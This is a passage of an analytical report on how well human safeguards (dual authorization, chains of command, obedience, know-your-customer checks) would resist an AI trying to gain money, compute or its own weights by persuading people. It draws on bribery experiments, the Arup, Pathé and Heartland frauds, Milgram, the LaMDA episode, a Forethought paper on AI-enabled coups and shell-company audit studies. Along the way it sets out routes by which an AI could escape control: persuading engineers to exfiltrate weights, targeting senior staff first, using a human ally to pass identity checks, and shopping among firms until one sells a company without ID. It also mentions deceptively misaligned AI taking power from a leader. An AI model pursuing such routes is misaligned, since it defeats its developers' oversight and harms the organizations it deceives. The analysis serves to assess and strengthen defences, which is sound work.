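*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) reports an experiment for a student seminar at the University of Passau in which a bribe succeeded only if two officials accepted it. To isolate the effect of talking, the officials decided separately in one version and first had 30 seconds to chat in the other. The 177 participants played for snacks instead of money, and the harm to society consisted of a torn sheet of blank paper.

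Without the chat, individual officials accepted half of the bribes and both officials accepted a quarter of them, as the formula for independent approvers predicts. With the chat, individuals accepted 52 percent and both accepted 41 percent. Talking hardly changed how often officials accepted, and mainly led the two officials in a pair to make the same choice. When one official accepted, the other also accepted about 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when they couldn't talk. Joint refusals also rose, from 25 to 38 percent.

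The reward was only snacks and the only thing harmed was blank paper, so these acceptance rates are weak evidence about real corruption. The difference between the two versions is more informative, because the weak incentives were the same in both. But Horten had no version with a single official, so we can't tell from the experiment whether two officials who can talk to each other are any better than one.

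*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) had pairs of participants act as the briber, and both had to agree before they could pay. This requirement had no effect in a single round, but it reduced bribery when the players repeated the game. Horten says these pairs could not communicate, and suggests that communication explains why some studies find no benefit from a second person. One such study is a 2015 experiment by Frank and colleagues in China and Germany, where groups of three could talk before deciding. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the single-round result, where the pairs could not talk either. If a lone briber would pay half the time, each member of a silent pair would have to be willing about 71 percent of the time for the pair to pay as often. Perhaps sharing the decision made people that much more willing, or perhaps the experiment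 was too small to detect a modest effect.

Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019) found in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* that the four-eyes principle significantly reduced corruption, which they attribute to greater uncertainty. This reduction disappeared when they added an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. An AI trying to persuade both approvers could similarly learn what each would accept by talking to them, even if the approvers never discussed the request with each other.

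### From bribery to deception

All these experiments concern collusion for gain. The participants knew what they were agreeing to, and an official who refused gave up a profit. An approver whom somebody is trying to deceive has no such profit to give up. A treasury officer who discovers that an invoice is false loses nothing by refusing it and may save her job, so she doesn't have to be unusually honest to do the right thing.

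A second approver who can recognize a deception should therefore be more reliable than the officials in Schikora's game. But the experiments don't show how often an approver would recognize one, because nothing was hidden from the officials, who could see the size of the bribe and what the deal would cost other people.

The experiments are closer to the case where an AI wins an employee over to a cause. The convert then has a reason to persuade the colleague who holds the veto, much as the officials who favoured a deal tried to persuade their partners. The conversion rates of 53 and 73 percent suggest that someone with a formal veto can be won over quickly. The rates are probably too high for a real attempt, because Schikora's participants earned only about €14 on average and risked neither their jobs nor prosecution. An AI that starts with no money also can't offer the colleague a share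 of the proceeds, so the convert has to make the colleague care about the cause. The section on audits covers losses from frauds in which employees steal together for ordinary profit.

### The Arup and Pathé frauds

Two large frauds are better tests of deception than the bribery games. One was at Arup, an engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees. In January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The message concerned a secret transaction, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post. The employee then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues but were *deepfakes*, AI-generated imitations of real people. Over about a week, he made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five bank accounts.

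The Arup employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, and the fraud caused a loss of $25.6 million (Fortune, 2024). A senior police officer told reporters that the fraudsters had applied subtle peer pressure by filling the call with apparent colleagues (Tech Monitor). The employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters (Dezeen). All the transfers had gone through by the time the police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Arup said that the fraud had not compromised any of its internal systems.

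The police and press accounts follow one employee and mention no second approver. The office may have allowed one person to release payments that averaged more than HK$13 million. Or a colleague may have released them after seeing an amount, an account number and an assurance that the finance chief had ordered the transfers. Outsiders can't tell which happened, so the case is poor evidence that dual authorization failed. It is better evidence that a large international company can lose a lot of money after fraudsters deceive one person.

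The video call also made it look as though several people had approved the request. The employee saw the finance chief with a group of colleagues and could reasonably have assumed that others had already considered the transaction. But the same fraudsters were behind everyone he saw, and a single conversation with the real headquarters exposed them.

Having a second person involved did not prevent a fraud at Pathé Netherlands, the Dutch branch of a French cinema company. In March 2018, its managing director received emails that appeared to come from the head of the parent company and asked for money for a confidential acquisition in Dubai. The managing director shared the emails with the finance chief, and together they paid more than €19 million in several instalments. An Amsterdam court described the events later that year, when the finance chief challenged his dismissal.

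The finance chief had the seniority to object, the training to judge a payment, and nothing to gain from the fraud. But he saw the same emails as the managing director, and the demand for secrecy discouraged both from asking the people who would have known there was no acquisition. They shared a false premise, as described in the previous section, and a third approver who read the same emails would probably have added little. They also believed they were obeying the same superior, a problem discussed in the section on chains of command.

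Requests for secrecy helped the fraudsters in both cases by cutting their victims off from other sources of information. A company could treat any request to keep a payment secret as a warning sign and require an extra approver from outside the group that knows about the deal. This would annoy executives negotiating genuine acquisitions, but they are a small share of the people who ask for payments.

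### Access to model weights

An AI that wants to escape its developer's control might try to persuade an employee to copy its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. In a 2023 post on the security of frontier models, Anthropic recommended that AI developers use a form of dual authorization in which no employee has permanent access to the most critical systems. An employee who needs access must ask a coworker for it, give a business reason and accept a time limit.

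When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. It also described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, these limits would give other people more time to notice a transfer if an AI persuaded both employees to authorize it.

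The control resembles the committee version of the AI box game that Yudkowsky proposed but never ran. An engineer whom the AI has convinced would have to convince a coworker too, or give a business reason that looks ordinary. The second option seems easier because engineers have legitimate reasons to work with weights, so the coworker will have approved many honest requests before seeing a dishonest one. The coworker may also rely on the same AI for advice, which the section on independent judgment considers.

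Anthropic's announcement is evidence about its controls in 2025, but it doesn't establish how they operate in 2026, how often the second person refuses, or who can change the rule. Two-party authorization protects the weights only as well as the company protects the software that enforces it. NIST recommends dual authorization for changes to selected systems too. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces the text, which requires both people to have the expertise to judge whether the change is correct and makes both accountable for it.

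### When a second approver adds protection

The chance that two people approve a bad request is the chance that the first approves it times the chance that the second approves it after the first has. In the previous section's example, the first person approved 30 percent of the AI's requests, and requiring approval from an independent colleague with the same approval rate reduced the share approved to 9 percent. A colleague who signs 95 percent of requests that already have one signature would reduce it only to 28.5 percent. At Pathé, the chance of a second approval was probably close to 100 percent once the managing director believed the emails.

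The best way to lower the second figure against deception is to give the second approver separate information. Suppose she phones the real supplier to check four out of every five payments, always learns the truth when she does, and signs the rest without reading them. The AI's chance of success falls to 6 percent, compared with 9 percent when the second approver is an independent colleague who thinks carefully about every request but sees only the paperwork. Separation of duties has a similar advantage, because the warehouse worker can expose an invented delivery without being good at spotting lies.

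The second approver also needs to be able to refuse in practice. The bribery games suggest that a formal veto isn't enough, since Schikora's officials had one and usually gave it up within a minute or two. Employees need to be able to refuse routinely, without having to defend the decision to an angry manager. They also need to know enough to see what is wrong with a request. An approver who doesn't understand technical requests can either block them all or trust the colleagues who wrote them, and most organizations couldn't function if she blocked them all.

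Separate information doesn't help if the second approver shares in the gain, because she may see exactly what is happening and approve it anyway. This could happen if an insider offers to split the money, or if an AI persuades two employees to support the same cause. NIST suggests rotating the duty of second approver to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation makes it harder for two people to build an understanding, as Schikora's pairs could over ten rounds. An employee whom the AI has persuaded will also find it harder to prepare the next reviewer in advance if he doesn't know who it will be. However, a new approver may know less about the work.

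Approvers who talk can share what they know, but they can also talk each other into approving a request. One compromise is to have each approver record a decision before they discuss the request, and to treat any initial refusal as final unless somebody outside the pair reviews it. In Schikora's game, the rate of corrupt deals among pairs with full bribes was 47 percent. It would have been about 24 percent if the officials' first choices had been final and they had still chosen as they did.

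## Chains of command

Many of the people whose consent an AI needs stand above or below one another in a *chain of command*, the order of ranks through which instructions pass down and requests pass up. An employee whom an AI has convinced must take the case to superiors, any of whom can refuse, while a convinced superior can order subordinates to act. Two treasury officers who must both approve a payment, by contrast, usually hold similar ranks, and neither can order the other to sign.

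Suppose that moving a block of servers requires the consent of an engineer, her manager and their director, and that the AI has a 30 percent chance of convincing whichever one it approaches first. If it starts with the engineer, and the manager and director each accept a proposal from below 20 percent of the time, it succeeds 1.2 percent of the time. If it starts with the director, and the other two each carry out an order 95 percent of the time, it succeeds 27 percent of the time. Even if the AI has only a 5 percent chance of convincing the director, starting with the director works almost four times as often as starting with the engineer.

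The figures are illustrative, and the comparison depends on how readily superiors refuse and subordinates obey.

### An engineer at Google

In 2022, Google software engineer Blake Lemoine was testing LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, for prejudice, for instance against certain religions. He kept talking to it out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he says in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). LaMDA also produced statements about loneliness and a fear of being turned off. Lemoine, who calls himself a Christian mystic priest, came to believe that it was *sentient*, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own.

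In April, Lemoine shared a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" with Google executives. It included a transcript of conversations with the chatbot. Prater (2022) reports in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* that vice president Blaise Aguera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, rejected his claims. Google said that its ethicists and technologists had also reviewed the claims and told him there was a lot of evidence against sentience and none for it. Lemoine recalls one vice president laughing at him and explaining that Google didn't take souls seriously.

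Lemoine also looked for help outside the company. He published a list of people he had consulted, which MobileSyrup (2022) reported included US government employees. He told Wired that he had put LaMDA in touch with a lawyer, whom LaMDA "chose to retain". According to Lemoine's account in Fortune (2022), the lawyer later backed off because he feared disbarment.

On 6 June, Lemoine announced that Google had put him on paid leave, and he then published the transcript. Google fired him in July. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies (CNN, 2022). Lemoine had gained a lot of publicity, but he had no access to LaMDA during his leave, and Google never accepted that LaMDA was sentient.

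This was an easy case for Google's managers. Most experts thought Lemoine was plainly wrong, and he was asking the company to recognize a chatbot as a person and study its consciousness. An AI could give its convert a much stronger argument, such as a real saving on computing costs, and the convert could keep quiet about his other reasons. No one has identified a plan on LaMDA's part, so the episode shows how an organization treated a convert but provides little evidence about an AI that coaches one.

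The chain of command matters less if the person an AI persuades already has the access it needs. An engineer who can copy a file on his own doesn't need to convince a vice president. Lemoine needed to convince his superiors because he wanted Google to change its position, which no engineer can do alone.

Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. Suppose an AI talks to 300 employees and has a 1-in-300 chance of convincing each of them. It then has a 63 percent chance of convincing at least one person, but only a 0.3 percent chance of convincing any particular vice president. An AI with a low success rate will therefore convince mostly junior employees, because organizations have more of them, and those employees will have to persuade their superiors.

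### A chief executive in Kansas

Heartland Tri-State Bank, a small bank in the rural Kansas town of Elkhart (population about 2,000), had $139 million in assets and lent mainly to farmers. In 2023, its chief executive fell for a "pig butchering" scam, in which strangers gain a victim's trust, introduce a fake cryptocurrency investment, and show imaginary profits to draw in ever larger deposits. He began with small transactions in January. Between 30 May and 7 July, he initiated ten wire transfers totaling about $47.1 million of the bank's money.

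The main account of what happened is *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General. The wires went to a cryptocurrency wallet in the chief executive's name, and the money then went to accounts that Federal Reserve staff believed the scammers controlled. The wires ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million. In April 2022, by comparison, the bank had sent 16 wires, only one of them over $1 million.

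Heartland had several controls that should have applied. Its board tightened the rules on 24 June, after seven of the ten wires had gone out.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Daily limit of $5 million per sender, before 24 June | Three of seven wires exceeded it, by $1.7 million to $5.3 million |
| Daily limit of $3 million per sender, from 24 June | All three wires exceeded it, by $300,000 to $5 million |
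| More than one employee needed to complete a wire | Employees followed the rule |
| An officer's approval for every wire, from 24 June | The chief financial officer and other employees approved the wires |
| Reports to the authorities about suspicious transactions | The chief financial officer filed the first report on 24 July |

Senior employees set the limits aside to process the chief executive's requests, apparently on his instructions. They could see that the recipient was a cryptocurrency platform, an odd destination for a farm lender's money. They could also see that six of the wires were over the limit, which required no knowledge of cryptocurrency. Each wire had the required second person, as the section on dual authorization would recommend, but that person worked for the chief executive.

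The chief financial officer, who was responsible for reporting suspicious activity, had approved wires himself and worked under the chief executive. He bypassed the chief executive and alerted regulators on 21 July, two weeks after the last wire. Kansas regulators closed the bank a week later. Its failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $54 million.

Federal examiners had called the chief executive a *dominant official* in their 2017 and 2022 reports, meaning he was closely involved in daily operations and had outsized influence on the bank's policies and procedures. He had worked at Heartland and its predecessor for about 30 years, was one of its holding company's larger shareholders, and held leadership roles in the town. Small banks often have a dominant official, and the examiners did not consider this a problem in itself. In 2022 they judged Heartland's internal controls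 adequate, citing its separation of duties and dual controls.

The inspector general's office concluded that his role and reputation made employees reluctant to question him. This is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from interviews with Federal Reserve staff, who had supervised the bank from outside. The office also blamed employees' ignorance of cryptocurrency scams. As well as deferring to him, some employees may have been deceived into thinking that the wires were a legitimate investment.

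One senior regulator suggested requiring board approval for an officer's wires above a certain size. Six of Heartland's nine directors were outsiders, mostly farmers and local business owners. They might have known little about cryptocurrency, but the chief executive would have had to explain to people who did not work for him why a farm bank was buying so much of it. For the largest transfers, he would have been in Lemoine's position, having to persuade people who could refuse.

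Heartland is better evidence for persuasion-only takeover than most of the frauds that writers on the subject cite. The scammers had no authority in the bank, yet they obtained about a third of its assets by deceiving one man. The comparison is limited because Heartland was tiny, and larger banks have more people whom no single executive can intimidate. The theft also destroyed the bank within two months, so an AI that needed steady funding would have had to find another one.

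### Experiments on obedience

Researchers have tested how readily people carry out orders they have reason to refuse. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone 22 hospital nurses on their wards. He introduced himself as a doctor, though none of them knew him, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. Hospital rules forbade drug orders by telephone, and Astroten was not on the ward's approved list.

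In Hofling and colleagues' experiment, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was really harmless sugar, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse. People are evidently poor judges of how they would respond to an order, so an organization can't learn much by asking its staff whether they would stand up to the boss.

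Critics of the study point out that Astroten did not exist, so the nurses had no experience of its effects. The nurses also had little chance to consult anyone. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson changed both conditions in a 1977 study of 18 nurses. Their caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff and ordered about three times the usual dose of Valium, a familiar sedative. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues, and only two of the 18 were prepared to give the drug.

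The contrast is encouraging, but Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, so we can't separate the effect of knowing the drug from the effect of talking to colleagues. The studies were also small and 11 years apart. In that time, nurses may have become more willing to challenge doctors or more worried about lawsuits.

Stanley Milgram varied the conditions more systematically in his experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, for wrong answers. The other person was an actor who received no shocks. Milgram counted how many participants continued to the maximum.

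| Experiment | Condition | Obeyed fully |
|---|---|---|
| Hofling and colleagues | Unfamiliar drug, little chance to consult | 21 of 22 |
| Rank and Jacobson | Familiar drug, colleagues available | 2 of 18 |
| Milgram | Experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 |
| Milgram | Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Milgram | Two apparent fellow participants refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Milgram | Someone else presses the switch while the participant assists | 37 of 40 |
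| Milgram | Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 0 of 20 |

Some of Milgram's participants who received orders by telephone gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had asked for and told him they were following instructions. An AI that directs people from a distance, or through a convert who does, would have the same difficulty knowing whether they had obeyed. But Hofling's caller also used a telephone and met almost no resistance from nurses. The most likely explanation is that nurses took instructions from doctors by telephone all the time, whatever the rules said, while Milgram's participants were doing something strange and unpleasant. Distance seems to protect an organization much less when the order looks routine.

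Participants who only assisted were the most obedient in Milgram's table, and most employees who handle an improper transfer also only assist. A clerk who prepares the paperwork can reasonably feel that somebody else is moving the money.

The evidence that one open refusal could spread through an office is weaker than the drop from 26 to 4 in Milgram's results with dissenting peers implies. In 2009, the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Twenty-eight of 40 participants were willing to go on past that point. When participants first watched one other person refuse, 19 of 30 were still willing, only a slightly smaller share. Milgram used two dissenters to Burger's one, so perhaps a single objector is too easy to dismiss as an oddity.

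Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that many of Milgram's participants may have guessed that nobody was getting hurt. The psychologist Gina Perry later went through Milgram's archive and found that the experimenter often departed from his script to keep people going. She and her colleagues also reported that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. If so, Milgram's figure of 26 out of 40 overstates how many people would knowingly do serious harm on command.

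That criticism supports the objection from organizations when subordinates understand what an order will do, but less so when the order's harm is hidden. Heartland's employees fall in between. Like the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study, they had colleagues to consult and rules to point to, but they approved all ten wires. One difference is that a nurse who refuses a doctor can appeal to her own supervisor, while everyone at Heartland below the board answered to the chief executive.

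### The plot of 20 July 1944

People may also follow orders that serve a cause they would never have joined. On 20 July 1944, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb beside Adolf Hitler at his headquarters in East Prussia and flew back to Berlin. His fellow conspirators there intended to take over the government using Operation Valkyrie, an official plan for troops inside Germany to suppress an uprising. They would announce that Hitler was dead and that a clique of Nazi party leaders was trying to seize power, so that soldiers loyal to the regime would help overthrow it, believing they were defending it.

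The plan needed the authority of General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded those troops. Fromm telephoned the headquarters that afternoon, learned that Hitler had survived, and refused to issue the orders. The conspirators arrested him and sent them out anyway. An AI that can only talk could not have arrested Fromm, and would have had to find someone else with his authority or forge the orders in his name.

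Many officers further down obeyed at first. In Paris, where the military governor was one of the conspirators, troops arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and the security police. In Berlin, Major Otto Ernst Remer received orders to seal off the government quarter, and his battalion began to do so.

One of Remer's officers, Lieutenant Hans Hagen, became suspicious and went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Remer then went to see Goebbels, who telephoned Hitler's headquarters and handed Remer the receiver. Hitler asked whether Remer recognized his voice and ordered him to crush the revolt. Remer's men moved against the conspirators instead, and Stauffenberg was dead soon after midnight.

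The call let Remer check the one claim on which all his orders rested, that Hitler was dead, against a source outside the conspirators' control. He did not have to judge whether the orders were wise or lawful. The conspirators had hoped to isolate the headquarters but had failed to keep its lines closed. Remer's men followed him both before and after the call, so a single conversation was enough to turn the whole battalion, and the correction spread through the ranks as quickly as the deception had.

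The plot also failed for reasons other than the call. Hitler had survived, the conspirators lost several hours before sending the main orders, and German radio was already reporting that he was alive. Other commanders had been hesitating or making their own calls. Verification probably hastened the collapse and spared the regime a fight in the capital, but the conspirators would have struggled to convince people for long that Hitler was dead.

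Verification protected a murderous government in this case. A subordinate who checks an order with its supposed source can learn whether the order is authentic, but that doesn't help if an AI has persuaded the source to give it. If Heartland's employees had telephoned their chief executive, he would have confirmed every wire. Recognizing a voice, as Remer did, is also a less reliable test now, as the deepfakes at Arup showed. Placing the call oneself to a known place, as Goebbels did, remains more reliable.

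### Replacing subordinates with AI

All these cases depend on people who could have refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats this dependence as one of the main historical limits on power. Dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. A coup leader has to persuade enough soldiers to take part, and attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers remain loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Civil servants can work slowly, refuse an order or tell the public about it.

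AI labour could remove that limit if leaders replaced these people with systems that obey one person. Forethought's main concern is human leaders who want power for themselves, including the heads of AI companies (see the section on targets without a second approver). The argument also applies to a leader whom an AI has convinced. In the server example at the start of this section, each of the director's subordinates obeyed 95 percent of the time, so there would be only a 36 percent chance that twenty of them would all obey (0.95²⁰). If the twenty were AI systems that always obeyed the director, the chance would be 100 percent, and no employee would be left to report what he was doing.

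The replacement doesn't have to be complete. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But the argument requires AI that is far more capable than 2025 systems and can run robots and drones that fully replace soldiers. It also requires institutions willing to deploy that AI.

The best reply is that developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Such a system would have no job to lose and no respected boss of 30 years to disappoint. Human refusal is a fairly low standard to beat, since 21 of Hofling's 22 nurses complied and Heartland's staff approved all ten wires. Forethought accepts much of this. It does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because their use in armies and governments would attract scrutiny. It recommends training them to follow the law, and having military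 orders pass through several officials or require several approvals. It also suggests that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

Forethought doubts whether institutions would choose that design and get it right. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces and can give respectable reasons why military AI should obey him. Existing military systems follow instructions and leave legal judgments to their human operators, and commanders may not want a machine that overrules them during a war. The law can also be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when refusal matters most, and a leader could use AI advisers to prepare a legal justification that the military systems would accept.

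That last possibility is more worrying for AI subordinates than for human ones. If a dishonest justification satisfies nine in ten soldiers in a battalion of several hundred, dozens are left who could object. If it satisfies one copy of a military AI, it will probably satisfy nearly all of them, since Li and Hai found that repeated runs of one model agreed closely. Forethought proposes buying military systems from several independent AI developers, which would restore some of the variety found among human soldiers. The section on independent judgment returns to this problem.

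Another reply is that people would have to carry out the replacement. Engineers must build the systems, procurement officers must buy them, and legislators must usually fund them. Any of these people can object while they still have jobs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders the installation of loyal AI systems throughout the executive branch and succeeds despite resignations and a media outcry. That could happen, but it is a slow and public way to remove the need for people's consent, and an AI trying to arrange it by persuasion would face the ordinary chain of command until the replacement was nearly complete. The reply is weaker if institutions automate for innocent reasons, such as cutting costs or competing with a rival army, and a leader only later notices how few people he still needs.

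A leader who replaces his subordinates with AI systems may also misjudge whom the systems obey. Forethought considers the possibility that the AI systems used in a coup are *deceptively misaligned*, meaning that they appear to share their user's goals while pursuing others. The coup might then succeed only until the systems took power from the leader.

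## Know-your-customer checks on money and compute

At Heartland, everyone who approved the wires worked for the man who was sending them. An AI that wants a lot of money or computing power will usually also need a separate company to cooperate, such as a bank or a cloud provider, where the person it has convinced can't give orders. Many of these companies run a *know-your-customer check* to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for.

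When the customer is a company, the bank or seller first verifies that the company exists and checks the identity of the person applying. It then looks for the *beneficial owner*, the person who owns or controls the company and whose name may not be on its paperwork. Staff ask what the customer plans to do with the account and, once it is open, monitor whether the customer's activity matches those answers.

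Dual authorization requires two people to agree. In a know-your-customer check, one clerk may do all the work, and the check depends on whether she learns the truth about the customer. The check may therefore add only one or two people whose consent is required, and they will probably never hear the AI's argument. But they have separate information and a different employer, advantages that a second treasury officer often lacks.

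### An AI without a passport and an ally who has one

An AI has no passport or date of birth and can't legally own a company, so it can't open a bank account in its own name if the bank checks its customers' identities properly.

An AI's human ally can pass know-your-customer checks on its behalf. Suppose an AI convinces a retired accountant to start a company for it. She shows the bank her own passport, gives her real address and truthfully names herself as the owner. International standards define a beneficial owner as a natural person, so the form has no place to list software that drafts all of her decisions. She may have to be evasive about the company's purpose, but her answer could be partly true if the company also does some ordinary consulting.

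An ally inside an established company has less to explain to a seller, because the company passed the check years ago. When the engineer in the earlier server example orders machines, the seller sees a familiar customer that pays its bills. Her employer's approval process, covered in the section on procurement rules, can still stop her.

The check may still deter the accountant, because it puts her name in the bank's files and investigators would know whom to question. It also limits how much she can receive without attracting questions. A retired accountant can easily open an account, but she will have trouble explaining a £20 million deposit.

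### From account opening to a suspicious-activity report

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments, sets global anti-money-laundering standards for banks. Its members and most other countries have written those standards into national law. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes what a bank should collect before it opens an account for a company: proof of incorporation, the company's bylaws and its registered address. Most importantly, the bank needs a verified copy of the beneficial owner's passport or similar document, or a visit in person.

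The employee who handles the application can turn it down or send it to the bank's compliance department, whose officers can demand more documents or reject the customer. Under the *risk-based approach*, the central principle of the FATF rules, staff should check riskier customers more closely. Arriving with a suitcase of cash is legal, but the bank should ask where the money came from and report the visit. For some customers, such as foreign politicians, a senior manager has to approve the application.

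After the account opens, software typically compares each payment with the customer's usual pattern and flags the odd ones. An analyst looks at each flagged payment and may ask for an invoice or an explanation. If she isn't satisfied, she passes the case to a compliance officer, who decides whether to file a *suspicious-activity report* with the government. Many countries forbid the bank from telling the customer about the report.

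Filing a suspicious activity report does not by itself freeze an account. Someone at the bank must separately decide to hold a payment or drop the customer. An American bank ordinarily has 30 days to file after it detects the suspicious activity. At Heartland, the first report was filed 17 days after the last wire.

On paper, several people in a bank can each stop a customer. How often they do depends on their incentives, which conflict. According to Findley and colleagues, bankers who bring in more business can expect bonuses and promotion, while those who take on bad customers may lose their jobs. One senior banker told them that the usual response to a lapse was to "reach out and throttle an underling". They also cite a 2011 survey by the British regulator, which found that over half of banks had failed to carry out the extra checks on high-risk customers. Some banks explained that the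 customers were "very nice", which is discouraging given how much people in the persuasion experiments enjoyed talking to an AI.

### Buying a company without showing identification

A *shell company* has a legal identity but no real business. Buyers can set one up within days for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, and it can then own property and hold bank accounts. Most shell companies are legitimate, but for an AI with no legal identity, one with no recorded owner would be the closest substitute. International rules require that authorities be able to find out who owns any company, so in practice the firms that sell shell companies have to identify their buyers.

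In the 2012 report *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do so. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email inquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and what identification they would have to provide. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent fell short of the international standard, which the researchers took to be a certified copy of a government photo ID. That includes the 22 percent that asked for no identification.

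The researchers also varied the customer at random. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. Another worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption. A third was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and consulted for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. A fourth offered to pay extra for confidentiality. These are the results outside the United States, with the last three columns recalculated as shares of the firms that replied:

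| Customer | Inquiries | No reply | Asked for no ID | Asked for certified ID | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 45% | 16% | 34% | 20% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 19% | 33% | 18% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58% | 13% | 37% | 24% |
| Offered extra payment | 381 | 50% | 12% | 28% | 25% |

Among firms that replied to the inquiries Findley and colleagues sent, about a third asked for certified identification, whether the customer looked safe or alarming. Under a working risk-based approach, that share should have risen sharply with the risk. Findley and colleagues emphasize that firms asked the apparently corrupt customer for certified identification less often than they asked the baseline customer. That is true as a share of all inquiries, but most of the difference comes from firms that never replied.

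Some firms may have stayed silent as a polite way to refuse, which would make them look better. The researchers tested this by sending the silent firms a harmless note asking whether they were still in business, and 91 percent of those outside the United States ignored that too. Most of the silence therefore had nothing to do with suspicion. Suspicion does explain some of it, because the customers were assigned at random and the terrorism profile got noticeably fewer replies than the baseline.

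The seller's location mattered more than the customer's profile. A buyer would have needed to approach about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered a company without identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. In several places that license and inspect these firms, the firms nearly always required identification. This is good evidence that the check can work when governments enforce it, and that fairly poor countries can afford to do so.

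This result gives less support to the objection from organizations, because an AI could approach many firms until one agreed. About 8.4 percent of the inquiries outside the United States produced an offer with no identification required. If each inquiry had that chance independently, twenty inquiries would produce at least one such offer 83 percent of the time. Reporting did much to protect organizations in the earlier model, but it seems to have done little here. A few firms threatened to tell the police, but the researchers still completed their thousands of inquiries.

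The researchers collected offers and bought nothing, so some firms might have asked for a passport before they completed a sale. The evidence is also old, but Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report a repeat in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 inquiries. In the repeat, 10 percent of inquiries led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.7 percent in their count of the original test. Demands for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent of inquiries, while refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. The two lists of firms differed, so the small changes may mean little, but they don't suggest improvement.

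Governments had tightened the rules considerably in the meantime. One popular reform was a public register of company owners, but Britain's did not require proof of what people entered. Findley and colleagues found an owner listed there as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". They also compared jurisdictions' 2010 laws with how firms there behaved in the original test. Firms under stricter laws tended to behave better, but the strictness of the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in behaviour.

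### The same question put to banks

An anonymous company is of limited use to an AI until the company has a bank account. Findley and colleagues tested that step by setting up a dozen real shell companies and emailing about 5,000 banks, up to three times each, to ask for an account. They incorporated the companies in places with very different reputations, including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands and Papua New Guinea. Some emails demanded secrecy or mentioned the penalties for breaking the rules.

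The banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 23 percent. Much of the silence was probably innocent, since about three-quarters of the banks had ignored an earlier, harmless question. When the researchers phoned a sample of the silent banks, they couldn't reach most of them.

Banks refused more often when the email said the company's owner would not reveal his identity, or when the company had links to Pakistan, which the researchers chose to signal a risk of terrorist financing. Other warning signs made little difference. The 116 scholars the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected much larger effects. Banks also treated a company with a turnover of $30 million about the same as one with $500,000, which is hard to explain if they were knowingly taking risks for profit.

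The published version of the study, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), suggests that bank staff follow *organizational scripts*, standard routines applied to nearly everyone. If so, persuasion is less effective at a bank than one might fear. A clerk who sends every applicant the same list of documents won't shorten it for a charming customer. But she also won't lengthen it for a strange one, so an ally who can produce everything on the list will almost always get through.

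In about a third of the replies requesting identification, it was unclear that the document had to be the owner's, so a representative's passport might have been enough. Professional stand-ins often fill a shell company's official posts without knowing who owns it, so a bank can check such a person's passport carefully and still learn nothing about the owner.

These results come from email correspondence, and a bank that offers an account by email may still reject the customer after seeing the documents. They also concern customers who might be hiding something. A bank that fully complied with the rules would have asked the accountant in the earlier example for her passport, and she would have sent it. Better compliance would barely affect an AI whose human ally is willing to sign her own name, though it would make opening an account much harder for an AI with no ally.

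### Fictitious buyers of military equipment and radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programs for Congress. In two investigations, its staff posed as fictitious buyers and tried to obtain controlled goods, rather than only asking for offers.

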